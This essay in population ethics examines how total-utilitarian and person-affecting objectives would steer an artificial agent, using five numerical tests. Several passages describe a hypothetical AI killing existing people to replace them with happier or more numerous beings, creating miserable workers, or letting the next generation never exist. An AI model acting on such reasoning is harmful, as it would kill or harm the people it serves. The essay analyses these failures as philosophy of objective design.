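# Person-affecting restrictions on a utilitarian AI objective, and the incentive to create or remove beings

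## What goes wrong when an AI maximises total welfare

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who comes into existence, how many people there are and how well they live. Utilitarians judge outcomes by the welfare in them, and they agree that more welfare is better when the population is fixed. They disagree when a choice also changes the population, as when a couple decides whether to have a child or a government decides how hard to fight climate change. The problem is more serious for a designer who gives an artificial agent a utilitarian objective, because a powerful enough agent could create or end very many lives, and would do so whenever the objective favoured it.

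The simplest utilitarian objective is the total view. As Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, define it, one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more welfare in total. An outcome is a complete history of the world, including everyone who ever lives in it, and a person is any being, human or not, whose welfare counts morally. Write wᵢ(x) for the lifetime welfare of person i in outcome x. The value of the outcome is then

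V(x) = Σ wᵢ(x), summed over every person i who ever lives in x.

Total welfare, V, equals the size of the population multiplied by its average welfare. An agent with this objective chooses the outcome with the highest V from its option set, which is all the outcomes it could bring about in a given choice.

Lifetime welfare measures how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it. Zero is the line between a life worth living and one that is not, so anyone above zero raises the total just by existing. An early death lowers lifetime welfare. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) takes the harm of dying now to be the difference between how good the life would have been had it continued and how good it is if it stops. He also points out that killing a person does not remove her from the "timeless population", everyone who exists at some time in history, so the total still includes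 the welfare of her shortened life.

### Creating people and replacing them

The formula counts welfare the same whether it goes to someone already alive or to someone new. Chappell and colleagues point out that creating a person at welfare 100 therefore does more good than raising an existing person from 1 to 100, since the first adds 100 to the total and the second adds 99. The agent has a reason to keep creating people as long as each new person adds more welfare than everyone else loses. At the limit, this leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any world of excellent lives there is a better and much larger one in which every life is barely worth living. For example, 501 people at welfare 1 have a higher total than ten people at 50, whose total is 500.

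In defence of the total view, Chappell and colleagues note that intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable, and that a life barely worth living is still good to have. Defenders also point to impossibility theorems, which show that no theory of population can satisfy every principle people find attractive, so every theory has some implication that is hard to accept. In practice, crowding may also make everyone worse off, in which case maximising welfare does not mean maximising numbers. This last reply is weaker the fewer resources the agent needs to make new beings.

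The incentive to replace people is worse. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong made it central to a critique of total utilitarianism. He argued that, on this view, killing someone painlessly and without warning, then creating another equally happy being, is morally neutral. Killing a billion people is compulsory if it allows the creation of a billion and one. Because grief would lower total welfare, the view also favours killing whole families and communities so that nobody is left to mourn. The clearest case is replacing the entire human species with a slightly larger population.

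Armstrong also offered a version set in the present. Rich countries consume far more than poor ones and are only a little happier, so a total utilitarian should wish the rich gone, except for the farmers and scientists, who are spared only because everyone depends on them. Carl Shulman objected that farming and science may need most of the rest of the economy to support them. Armstrong accepted the correction but thought many people would still be surplus.

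Utilitarians usually object to plans that involve killing on the grounds that killing spreads fear, breaks trust, sets a precedent, and rests on calculations that people get wrong. These are good reasons for a human never to carry out such a plan. But on the total view they matter only as further welfare losses, and a very capable agent might be able to make those losses small. If it could kill without pain or warning and forecast the results well, it would have little reason under the total view to hold back.

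Armstrong also made a more technical objection, that a designer cannot defend the total view as a requirement of rationality. There are strong arguments that an agent should maximise the expected value of some utility function, because otherwise it can be led through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. But those arguments do not limit what the function values. An agent that prefers a trillion ecstatic lives to a far greater number of meagre ones is as coherent as an agent with the opposite preference. Adding up welfare also requires a common scale. Multiplying one person's utility function by a billion does not change the preferences it describes, so preferences alone cannot settle how much each person adds to the total. Any objective that adds welfare across people has this problem, with or without a person-affecting restriction, and the numerical cases below assume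 it has been solved.

### How the worry reached AI

The AI form of the replacement problem grew out of a question about preference utilitarianism, the version of the theory that aims to satisfy people's preferences. In May 2007 a user called DanielLC asked on Felicifa, an online forum for utilitarians, whether it would be much easier to change people's preferences to match the universe than to change the universe to match their preferences. Philosophers have since taken up the point. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke explores how far changing preferences can be a morally acceptable way of satisfying people, and finds some cases in which it seems right.

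DanielLC's question involved no killing. That step came from Wei Dai, in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, who imagined programming a superintelligent AI with

U(w) = the sum of w's utilities according to the people who exist in world-history w.

An AI that maximises total welfare might persuade everyone to be content with the universe as it is, or kill everyone now alive and create new people whose preferences are easier to satisfy. The victims' frustrated preferences still count against the second plan, because the victims also exist in world-history w. But the AI can outweigh them by choosing who the new people are and how many to create. Wei Dai then tried two other utility functions, which sum only over people who exist at a particular time, and these have their own problems.

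U adds up satisfied preferences and V adds up lifetime welfare, but both have the same fault. The agent can raise the total by influencing which people are counted.

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that if AIs turn out to be sentient, capable of far more pleasure than humans and far more numerous, then the most efficient way to maximise total wellbeing is to devote all resources to making AIs happy, even if this deprives humans. The piece is a polemic, and a good part of it concerns the alleged beliefs of people who work at AI companies. Those claims are shakier, and the conditional argument does not depend on them. The commentary's main target, Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, had already argued that digital minds might vastly surpass humans in several ways, including the number of lives they could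 add. The commentary concedes that Shulman and Bostrom do not go as far as leaving humans with nothing.

### The person-affecting restriction

An obvious diagnosis is that the total view treats people as places to put welfare, when welfare matters because it matters to people. Narveson (1967) gave the first sustained defence of this idea in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, as a utilitarian interpreting utilitarianism. He argued that the classical principle is that everyone should be as happy as possible. This means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, so the principle does not require creating more people.

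Narveson imagines a country named Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will soon rise greatly because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to become part of the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. Narveson sees the same trick in the argument that a couple ought to have a child because the child would be happy. Setting aside effects on parents and others, the birth increases nobody's happiness. The child may well be happy, but not happier than before, because the child did not exist before.

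Narveson later summarised the idea in a slogan, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome shares the intuition, although he ends up arguing against it, and he sees it in ordinary policy. Safer roads save people who then have children, and the combined welfare of all their descendants will generally be far greater than that of the people saved. When economists put a value on road safety, they routinely leave the descendants out, and hardly anybody objects.

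Philosophers turned the slogan into the person-affecting restriction, the principle that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. In *The Value of Existence*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) state more exactly that if A is better (or worse) than B, then A is better (or worse) than B for at least one individual who exists in A or in B. Most theorists who care about welfare readily accept this when both outcomes contain the same people. But if Peter has a good life in A and never exists in B, applying the restriction requires deciding whether A is better for him.

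The effect of the restriction depends on whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. If it can, creating someone with a good life is better for that person, and the restriction allows us to call it an improvement. The total view could then survive almost unchanged. If it can't, creating someone no longer counts as an improvement, but the restriction has a different problem, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz illustrate with a case they call Future Bliss or Hell. Present people fare equally well in two outcomes. In one, everyone in the future has an excellent life, and in the other, an equal number of different people have hellish lives. No future person exists in both outcomes, so the first is not better for anyone, and the restriction doesn't allow us to call it better.

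The best-known argument that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing comes from Parfit and Broome. Suppose it were better for Ann to live than never to have lived. Then never living would have been worse for her. But there would have been no Ann for it to be worse for, so the supposition must be false.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the second step does not follow. "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person. A state of affairs can exist as an abstract object even when it does not obtain, so in the actual world, where Ann is alive, all three exist, and it can be true that her existence is better for her than her non-existence. In a world without Ann, the person is missing, so the relation does not hold there. Broome could derive a contradiction only with an extra principle, roughly that A is better for a person than B only if B would be worse for her were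 B to come about, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz see no reason to grant it. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, also think the metaphysical argument fails. They say its crucial premise is too strong, because it would imply that no world is better than any other for any person.

Opponents of comparing existence with non-existence have another argument, which does not depend on what would be true if Ann had never lived. They argue that a life is good or bad for someone because of what it is like, for instance how happy it is. A life that never happens isn't like anything, so there is nothing to compare Ann's life with. This objection seems harder to answer than the first, since the fact that Ann actually exists doesn't supply the missing side of the comparison.

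One compromise is to decline to compare existence with non-existence but still say that a life of unrelenting suffering is simply bad for the person who has it, and that this can make an outcome worse. Chappell and colleagues observe that the same reasoning would make a happy life simply good for the person who has it, which leads back towards the total view. Anyone who wants the restriction to remove the incentive to create beings needs a reason to reject that second step.

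### Five tests

The five small numerical cases below show where an objective goes wrong. Each has two options. Option A leaves 10 existing people with lifetime welfare of 50 each, and option B changes this outcome.

| Test | Option A | Option B | Total in A | Total in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Costly creation | 10 existing people at 50 | The same 10 at 40, and 100 new people at 10 | 500 | 1,400 |
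| 2. Replacement | 10 existing people at 50 | The same 10, killed early, at 20, and 10 new people at 80 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3. Miserable workers | 10 existing people at 50 | The same 10 at 51, and 100 new people at −5 | 500 | 10 |
| 4. Depletion | 10 existing people at 50, and 10 successors at 50 | The same 10 at 51, and 10 different successors at 20 | 1,000 | 710 |
| 5. No successors | 10 existing people at 50, and 10 successors at 50 | The same 10 at 51, and nobody after them | 1,000 | 510 |

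The total view chooses B in the first two tests and A in the other three. The first two test the incentives that a person-affecting restriction is meant to remove, costly creation and replacement. The other three check whether the restriction overcorrects. In each of them, B is better by one point for every existing person, so an objective that counts only existing people will choose B.

In costly creation, existing people lose 100 points in total and the newcomers add 1,000. On the total view, ten newcomers would offset the loss, and an eleventh would make creating them the better outcome. Nobody in B has a bad life. The objection is that existing people lose welfare for the sake of something no one would have missed.

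Replacement can increase total welfare even if the new people are no happier than the people they replace. Killing each existing person reduces their lifetime welfare by only 30 points, from 50 to 20, because the welfare they have already had still counts towards the total. Creating ten people at 31 would therefore be enough to justify the killing (510 against 500), although their lives would be a good deal worse than the ones the victims would have had. But the total view attaches no value to killing as such. If the agent could leave the original ten at 50 and also create ten at 80, the total would be 1,300 and everyone would live. The danger arises when existing people are using something, such as land or energy, that the agent could turn into more welfare elsewhere.

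The total view's rejection of option B in the miserable workers test is welcome, but it depends on the number of workers, so it doesn't protect miserable people as such. With one worker at −5, option B totals 505 and the total view accepts it. With two workers the options tie, and with three or more the total view rejects option B. The objective is right to count the workers' suffering at full weight, which is why it rules out making a hundred people miserable for a trivial gain.

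The total view looks most plausible in cases of resource depletion. If ten existing people use up resources, they gain one point of welfare each but leave ten successors at 20 when there could have been ten at 50. Different people would be born under conservation, so it would not have made life better for the successors at 20, who would never have existed. The total view still favours conservation because it counts welfare regardless of whose it is, and the loss of 300 outweighs the gain of 10.

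Few people would dispute those last two verdicts, but philosophers disagree about the right answer to the no successors test. Narveson discusses an early version from J. J. C. Smart, who asked whether one would be indifferent between a universe of one million happy beings and a universe of two million, all equally happy. Smart could not help preferring the second, and admitted that he did not know how to argue with anyone who felt otherwise. Narveson replies that how large a population one likes is a matter of taste, so long as its size does not affect how well people live. Pummer's *Adding Happy People* argues instead that we have about as much reason to settle other planets and bring about trillions of happy lives as we would have to prevent trillions of miserable ones. Chappell and colleagues suggest that a view is arguably too nihilistic to take seriously if it implies that a universe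 full of flourishing lives is no better than a barren rock.

People who hold strict person-affecting views usually want to prevent human extinction because it would kill the people now alive. The test removes that reason. Nobody in option B dies early, and the last generation is slightly better off for being the last, but the 10 people who would have come next never exist. Someone who still feels that B is worse is giving weight to the good lives those people would have had.

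The same consideration drives the total view in costly creation (test 1), and the two tests differ only in the size of the losses and gains. Keeping the successors in test 5 lowers existing people's welfare by 10 points and adds 500 points of new welfare. In costly creation, existing people lose 100 points and the newcomers add 1,000. An objective could treat the two tests differently by giving new lives some weight, but less than existing ones, a moderate position that Chappell and colleagues find more plausible than the strict one. If new people's welfare counted at a twentieth of its value, the agent would keep the successors in test 5 (525 against 510) and refuse to create the newcomers in test 1 (450 against 500). But it would still create the newcomers if there were enough of them. With 201 of them at welfare 10 instead of 100, the discounted total in test 1 is 500.5, which exceeds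 the 500 without them.

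## Choosing whose welfare counts

A designer can build the person-affecting restriction into an objective by keeping the total view's sum and leaving some people out of it. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, describes person-affecting views this way, as changes to the scope of the utilitarian sum. Each view treats some people as "extra", and the welfare of extra people counts for less or for nothing. Everyone else makes up the counted set, C. If extra people count for nothing, the objective becomes

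V_C(x) = Σ wᵢ(x), summed over every person i in C who ever lives in x.

There are three main rules for choosing C. Write P(x) for the set of everyone who exists at some time in outcome x.

| View | Counted set | People left out |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | C = everyone alive at the time of choice | The dead and everyone who is yet to exist |
| Necessitarianism | C = P(x₁) ∩ P(x₂) ∩ … ∩ P(xₙ), where x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes in the option set | Anyone missing from at least one outcome |
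| Actualism | C = P(x*), where x* is the outcome that in fact comes about | Anyone who never exists |

Presentism counts the fewest people and actualism the most. Anyone alive when the agent chooses exists at some time in every outcome the agent can still bring about, so all present people are necessary people. Anyone who exists in every possible outcome also exists in the one that actually happens, so all necessary people are actual people.

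Presentism and necessitarianism differ on future people who will exist whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent can bury waste under an isolated community, where it will leak in a century, and the same people will be living there then whether or not the agent buries it. Presentism gives their welfare no weight because they aren't alive yet, while necessitarianism gives it full weight. In practice few future people are like this, since most large decisions affect who meets whom and when, and therefore who is born. The more options the agent has, the fewer people will exist whichever one it chooses.

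Greaves writes in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, that presentism has few serious defenders. Peter Singer discusses necessitarianism sympathetically, under the name "the prior existence view", without strongly advocating it, and David Heyd advocates it outright. Greaves thinks actualism is perhaps the most popular of the three. Beckstead also lists comparativism, which leaves out anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes being compared. With only two options, it counts the same people as necessitarianism.

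Existing in an outcome has to mean existing at some time in it, as in Broome's timeless population. If it meant being alive after the agent acts, the agent could remove people from an outcome by killing them. In the replacement test, the ten victims would then be missing from option B, so nobody would be necessary, and necessitarianism would score both options at zero. On the timeless reading, the victims still belong to option B with a welfare of 20 each, so the agent compares a total of 200 for option B with 500 for the other option.

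### Presentism on the five tests

In each of the five tests, presentism adds up the welfare of the ten existing people and ignores everyone else.

| Test | Presentist total in A | Presentist total in B | Presentism chooses | Total view chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Costly creation | 500 | 400 | A | B |
| 2. Replacement | 500 | 200 | A | B |
| 3. Miserable workers | 500 | 510 | B | A |
| 4. Depletion | 500 | 510 | B | A |
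| 5. No successors | 500 | 510 | B | A |

Presentism and the total view give different answers in every case. An AI with a presentist objective would not make existing people worse off for the sake of newcomers, or kill them to make room for happier people. But it would also accept creating a hundred miserable workers, leave the next generation poor, and let the population die out. Necessitarianism gives the same answers as presentism, because the ten existing people are the only ones who appear in both options.

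Presentism gives new people's welfare a weight of zero, which removes both the agent's reason to create happy beings and its reason not to create miserable ones. The agent still counts the effects that new beings have on the people who do count, so it has a reason to create beings as tools, even miserable ones, whenever doing so would benefit those people overall.

A presentist agent will create any number of miserable workers if this makes existing people at all better off, whether the workers' welfare is −5 or −5,000. An AI that can easily produce conscious workers might therefore still create vast numbers of them, and it would have less reason than a total utilitarian to make their lives good. It will count the workers' welfare only in choices it makes after they exist. The usual fix is to count bad lives regardless of who has them, and Beckstead calls such views asymmetric.

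Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, describe a case in which a person faces the same temptation. Wilma has a genetic disease that would give any child of hers a miserable life, though even a miserable child would meet her emotional needs. There is a cure, but it would cost her a great deal. Her options, with her welfare first, are:

- stay childless (10, and no child)
- have the child without the cure (12, and the child at −1)
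- take the cure and have a happy child (2, and the child at 10).

Wilma is the only person who exists in all three outcomes, and the only one of the two who is alive now. Presentism and necessitarianism both imply that she should have the miserable child.

The depletion result is a milder form of Greaves's Future Bliss or Hell objection to presentism. Since nobody in either future is alive yet, presentism ranks bliss and hell as equally good, which Greaves calls obviously absurd. This tie is dangerous in an agent that maximises, because the agent would choose hell for any small benefit to a present person. Necessitarianism does better if the same people will exist either way. If the ten successors in the depletion test were the same ten people in both options, necessitarianism would favour conserving the resources (1,000 against 710), while presentism would still favour using them up (510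 against 500).

One response is the moderate position, which gives extra people a reduced weight. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret* (2021) also favours modest partiality, towards people who are actual independently of the choice. Any weight between a thirtieth and a tenth leads the agent to choose option A in all five tests, but this result again depends on the numbers. With ten miserable workers instead of a hundred, the agent refuses to create them only if the weight is above a fifth, and at that weight it accepts costly creation. Beckstead similarly argues that moderate views behave much like the total view if the weight is high and share many of the problems of strict views if it is low.

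### Actualism and choices that change their own verdict

Actualism is meant to count the welfare of future people without counting the welfare of people who will never exist. The philosopher W. V. Quine held a view of this kind. He thought that the interests of future people matter if those people will be actual, and he was unwilling to recognise possibilities that never come about (Gustafsson 2024, *The Need for Merely Possible People*).

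Actualism also seems to explain why people feel free not to have happy children but bound not to have miserable ones. Suppose an agent could create Eve, with a welfare of 10, but doesn't. Eve never exists, so no actual person has lost anything. If the agent creates Adam, with a welfare of −5, he is an actual person with a miserable life, and the agent has done wrong.

If the agent decides not to create Adam, he never exists, so his suffering doesn't count, and creating him would also have been permissible. Creating Adam is therefore wrong if the agent does it and permissible if it doesn't. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, calls this an elusive permission, because it disappears when anyone acts on it. Most people would say that creating Adam is wrong whether or not anyone does it.

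The miserable workers test is worse, because the agent is wrong whichever option it chooses. If it creates the workers (option B), they are actual, so option B scores 10 and option A scores 500, and it should have chosen A. If it doesn't create them (option A), only the ten existing people are actual, so option B scores 510 and option A scores 500, and it should have chosen B. The table below gives the actualist totals for all five tests, first assuming the agent chooses A and then assuming it chooses B.

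| Test | If the agent chooses A | If the agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Costly creation | A 500, B 400 | A 500, B 1,400 |
| 2. Replacement | A 500, B 200 | A 500, B 1,000 |
| 3. Miserable workers | A 500, B 510 | A 500, B 10 |
| 4. Depletion | A 1,000, B 510 | A 500, B 710 |
| 5. No successors | A 1,000, B 510 | A 500, B 510 |

Under actualism, whatever the agent does is right in every test except the one with miserable workers. This includes killing ten people and replacing them, because once the replacements exist, their 800 points of welfare count and outweigh the 300 that the victims lost. Greaves makes a similar objection using a blissful future and a mediocre one, each with a different population. If the mediocre future is the actual one, actualism ranks it above the blissful one. Greaves argues that the ranking of two outcomes should not depend on which one happens.

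This makes actualism a poor guide for an AI. The agent can't work out which option is best until it knows who will exist, and that depends on which option it takes. If it starts by predicting that it will replace everyone, replacement scores highest, so it goes on to replace them.

In *Voices from another world*, Hare (2007) argues that views of this kind have absurd implications when an act affects who will exist. He distinguishes two versions. Strong actualism, the one described so far, judges every option by its effects on the people who actually exist. Weak actualism judges each option by its effects on the people who would exist if the agent chose it. Campbell and Kaczmarek point out that weak actualism isn't really about actual people and rename it "conditional maximization".

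Under weak actualism, whether an act is permissible doesn't depend on whether anyone does it. Creating Adam is wrong either way, because if he existed he would be worse off than if he had never existed. In the table, the first column of totals determines whether option A is permissible, and the second determines whether option B is. Both options are therefore wrong in the miserable workers test and permissible in the other four. An agent with this objective is still permitted to kill and replace people, but not required to.

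Daniel Cohen has tried to repair strong actualism. He accepts that every option can be wrong but argues that wrongness comes in degrees, so an agent should choose the option it expects to be least wrong. Campbell and Kaczmarek illustrate this with a choice between creating Adam at −5 and creating Eve at −100. Under strong actualism, the agent should have created whichever of the two it didn't create, while under Cohen's rule it should create Adam. The rule would also sensibly favor refusing to create the miserable workers, because refusing falls 10 points short of the best option and creating them falls 490 points short. Campbell and Kaczmarek are still troubled that an agent who follows Cohen's rule knows it is doing something wrong when a permissible alternative is available.

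Spencer's own proposal, stable actualism, keeps permissions that an act creates for itself and rejects elusive ones. An option passes if it is best for the people who actually exist and also best for the people who would exist if the agent chose it. If no option passes, every option is wrong under one version of the theory, while another version permits whichever option has the least "regret", meaning the smallest shortfall for the people who would exist under it. The second version does not permit creating the miserable workers.

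Spencer sees nothing wrong with a choice that makes itself right. If we create a happy person, it is fitting to be glad that we did, and if we don't, neither option looks like a mistake. That seems reasonable when nobody else is affected. It seems much less reasonable in the replacement test, where stable actualism also approves of the killing once the agent has done it. Spencer accepts something close to this in a case from Melinda Roberts. In the first option, one person has a welfare of 100 and a second person never exists. In the second option, the first person has 0 and the second has 100. He thinks both options are permissible if the agent chooses the second option.

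Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that all these theories also give the wrong answer in Wilma's case. If she has the miserable child, both of them count, and their total of 11 is less than the 12 they would have had with the cure. If she stays childless, only she counts, and her 10 is less than the 12 she would have had with a miserable child. Only the cure isn't wrong if she chooses it, so she must have a happy child, even though this leaves her 8 points worse off than staying childless. If having a miserable child had not been an option, she could have stayed childless without doing anything wrong. The objective was supposed to remove the pressure to create people when doing so makes existing people worse off, but in this case it creates that pressure again.

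Gustafsson shows that actualism can also fail the actual people it is meant to serve. Suppose an agent can stop now, leaving Alice with a welfare of 2, or continue to a second choice. There it could create Bob, which gives Alice 1 and Bob 7, or not create him, which gives Alice 3. The agent knows that if it continued it would create Bob, because Bob would then be actual and the total would be 8 instead of 3. But it is going to stop, so Bob will not exist and only Alice counts. Stopping gives her 2 and continuing would give her 1, so the agent stops. Alice ends up with 2, although she could have had 3 if the agent had continued and not created Bob.

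An agent could try to avoid this by choosing the best overall plan and ignoring predictions about whether it will follow through. This works in Alice's case, but Gustafsson constructs a three-stage case where the problem returns. His argument assumes that the agent can't control its later choices. An AI able to bind itself in advance could give Alice 3. But it could also commit to creating Bob and leave Alice with 1, which actualism would also permit, since Bob would then be actual.

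## Comparing outcomes that contain different people

In the depletion test, using up the resources isn't worse for any of the successors, because conservation would have produced different people. This is an instance of the non-identity problem, which Parfit named and made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Parfit's simplest example is a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start that affects him all his life, though his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Most people think she should have waited, and the natural explanation is that her decision was bad for her child. But her decision wasn't worse for him, because his life is worth living and he would never have existed if she had waited. If existence can benefit a person, her decision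 was good for him.

The problem arises because identity depends on the timing of conception. Parfit argues that a child conceived more than a month earlier or later would be a different child. A policy can shift this timing for a whole community, and he asks how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. In his own version of the depletion case, a community uses up resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves its descendants much worse off for many centuries afterwards. The choice is worse for nobody who ever lives, but Parfit still thinks that such a large fall in the quality of life must count against it.

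Some harms to future people don't raise this problem. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it wounds a child a hundred years later, the same child would have existed without the glass and would have walked through unharmed.

We could defend the natural explanation by letting "her child" mean whichever child the girl has, so that waiting would have been better for her child. Parfit objects that this only sounds like a familiar principle. He compares it to praising a general for always making his side the winning side, when the general does so by switching sides whenever he is about to lose. Appealing to rights doesn't solve the problem either. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man whose mother had been 14 when she had him wrote angrily to *The Times*. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit agrees with the politician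 that it would have been better if the mother had waited. But he doesn't think the reason can be that she violated her son's right to a good start, because the son would waive that right.

Parfit's partial answer is a principle he labels Q. If two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one whose inhabitants have the lower quality of life is worse. Under Q, conservation is better in the depletion test, but Q doesn't apply to outcomes with different numbers of people. It also doesn't refer to anyone being worse off than they would have been, so it lacks the explanation that the person-affecting restriction was supposed to provide.

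### Accepting the narrow verdict

A designer could accept the narrow view, on which creating a worse-off person is no worse than creating a different, better-off one. Necessitarianism is the simplest example. It would still favour depletion if the successors had a welfare of 1 instead of 20, even if each existing person gained only a tenth of a point. An agent with this objective would give no weight to the next generation's standard of living whenever its choice also changed who belonged to that generation.

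Some philosophers accept the narrow verdict. David Boonin argues that it is permissible to create either of two different people when one's life would be well worth living and the other's would be significantly worse but still worth living. Risberg, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, objects that Boonin's argument would also permit creating someone whose life is not worth living. Fischer (2025), in *Couldn’t Be Happier*, raises a worry about the opposing intuition that there is a moral reason to create the person with the better life.

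The philosopher Tomi Francis has an argument that makes the narrow verdict harder to accept. Suppose Adam already exists and the agent will create either Eve or Steve. Its options are:

- Adam at 99 and Eve at 100
- Adam at 100 and Eve at 99
- Adam at 99 and Steve at 1.

Adam at 100 with Eve at 99 is exactly as good as Adam at 99 with Eve at 100, because the two outcomes only swap the welfare levels of two people who matter equally. The first is better than Adam at 99 with Steve at 1, because Adam gains a point and the agent creates a happier person. The second must therefore be better than the outcome with Steve too. Adam has 99 in both of those, so the improvement must come from creating Eve instead of Steve. To reject this conclusion, a defender of the narrow view must deny that the swap is neutral, deny that Adam's gain decides the comparison between the first outcome and the one with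 Steve, or deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. A defender can also concede that creating Eve is better and claim only that creating Steve is permissible.

### Matching people across outcomes

Wide views avoid the verdict of narrow views by comparing the welfare of different people across outcomes. This involves matching people in one outcome with people in the other, comparing welfare within each pair, and either ignoring anyone left over or applying a separate rule to them. If both outcomes contain successors, how well the successors fare in one is judged against how well those in the other fare.

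The most developed version comes from Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. It borrows from the philosopher David Lewis the idea that a person's "counterparts" represent him or her in other possible worlds. For Lewis, counterparts are people who resemble each other in ways that vary with the context. Meacham wants a fixed relation for moral purposes, so that whether the girl should have waited doesn't depend on how someone describes the case. For any two available outcomes X and Y, the matching from X to Y has to meet four conditions:

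1. Nobody in X has more than one counterpart in Y, and no two people in X share a counterpart.
2. Anyone who exists before the choice has a counterpart with exactly the same history up to that point.
3. As many people in X as possible have a counterpart in Y.
4. No other matching that meets the first three conditions gives the people in X a smaller total shortfall from the best welfare available to them or their counterparts.

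The third condition gives the relation its name, because it saturates the two populations with pairs. The fourth determines who is left unmatched. Suppose one option creates a single person at 10, and another creates two people, at 10 and 5. Only one of the two can be the single person's counterpart. Matching the person at 5 would make her seem to have lost five points, so the fourth condition matches the person at 10 instead. Adding the person at 5 then counts as harming nobody. The agent must work out the matching separately in each direction, because the best matching from X to Y may not be the reverse of the best matching from Y to X.

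In the depletion test, each of the ten existing people is matched with the same person in the other option. Under the third condition, all ten successors in option A are then matched with the ten in option B. It makes no difference how they are paired, because all successors in the same option have the same welfare.

| Matched people | Welfare in A | Welfare in B | Total change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
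| 10 existing people, matched with themselves | 50 | 51 | +10 |
| 10 successors, matched with 10 different people | 50 | 20 | −300 |

Option B is 290 points worse, so the agent conserves the resources. Meacham's own choice rule permits whichever option has the smallest total shortfall, which is also option A (10, against 300 for option B). By the same procedure, the 14-year-old girl should wait.

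Matching also blocks the repugnant conclusion. Suppose the agent must create either ten people at welfare 100 or a huge population at welfare 1. Ten members of the huge population are matched with the ten happy people, and each falls 99 points short, for a total loss of 990. The rest are unmatched and add nothing to offset that loss, however many there are.

Costly creation still fails, as a designer would want, because the hundred newcomers have no counterparts and the existing people lose 100 points. In the replacement test, killing counts as a harm because the second condition matches each victim with his or her own longer life. Without that condition, the newcomers at 80 could be matched with the existing people at 50, and killing people to replace them would count as harming nobody.

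Matching doesn't help in the no successors test, where the people who would have come next have no counterparts. Existing people gain a point each, so option B wins. The problem gets worse if the agent can choose between conserving for ten successors, depleting and leaving ten successors at 20, and depleting with no successors at all. Meacham's rule selects the last of these, because existing people get 51 and there are no successors who are worse off than their counterparts. The agent can therefore satisfy the rule by preventing the next generation from existing.

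The more basic objection is that two matched successors are still different people, so conservation would not benefit those at 20. Meacham replies that people instinctively pair individuals when judging such cases, which would explain why the girl's decision seems worse for her child. But Meacham also grants that anyone who keeps Lewis's ordinary relation for questions of identity could fairly call the result only "person-affecting-ish". A designer can use the algorithm without believing the metaphysics, but it then has less justification, and what remains is the kind of new principle that Parfit thought the phrase "her child" obscured.

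"Narrow" and "wide" come from Parfit, who used them somewhat differently. On his narrow principle, an outcome is worse for people if it is worse, or bad, for those who live in it. His two wide principles assume that causing someone to exist can benefit that person. They compare how much each outcome benefits the people who live in it; one principle uses the total benefit and the other uses the average per person. Parfit's wide total principle therefore gives an agent a reason to create happy people, whereas a wide view in the sense used here only requires the agent to create the happier of two people if it is going to create one of them.

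### Thornley's dilemma for narrow views

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues that no person-affecting view, narrow or wide, can be right. The argument is about what an agent may do, so it also applies to someone who has conceded that creating Eve is better than creating Steve. Thornley argues against the principle that, other things being equal, we may create people with good lives but don't have to. He uses three cases in which Amy and Bobby are possible people and nobody else is affected.

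| Case | Options |
|---|---|
| One-Shot Non-Identity | Amy at 1, or Bobby at 100 |
| Expanded Non-Identity | Amy at 1, or Bobby at 100, or both at 10 |
| Two-Shot Non-Identity | First Amy at 1 or nobody, then Bobby at 100 or nobody |

Narrow views permit either option in One-Shot Non-Identity. But if the agent can also create both people at welfare level 10, any narrow view implies at least one of three unattractive verdicts.

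It could still permit creating Amy alone. But creating both would be better for Amy, would add only a person with a good life, and would leave the two equally well off. A defender might answer that creating both harms Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley replies that this is a reason to create Bobby alone. It is no reason to create Amy alone, since Bobby then has no life at all.

A narrow view could instead permit creating both, which would leave Bobby with 10 instead of 100 so that Amy could have a mediocre life. Even the total view forbids this, because total welfare would be 20 instead of 100. The narrow view would therefore be more willing than the total view to make someone worse off for the sake of a newcomer. Bobby's loss counts even though his existence depends on the agent's choice, because he exists in both of the options being compared.

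If the narrow view permits only Bobby at 100, then adding an option has made it wrong to create Amy alone, even though the added option is also wrong to choose. Thornley likens this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waiter tells him there is also cherry.

Jonas Hertel suggested, as a reason for the switch, that creating Amy at 1 harms her once both people could have 10. Thornley answers that creating Bobby instead does nothing for Amy, who would lose a good life. The suggestion also seems to rest on counting harms against an option but never counting good lives in its favour, which causes a problem in the case of twins. Parents could divide their attention so that the twins get 99 and 100, or 100 and 99. Either way, one twin is worse off than they could have been, so the only way to harm nobody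 is to have neither.

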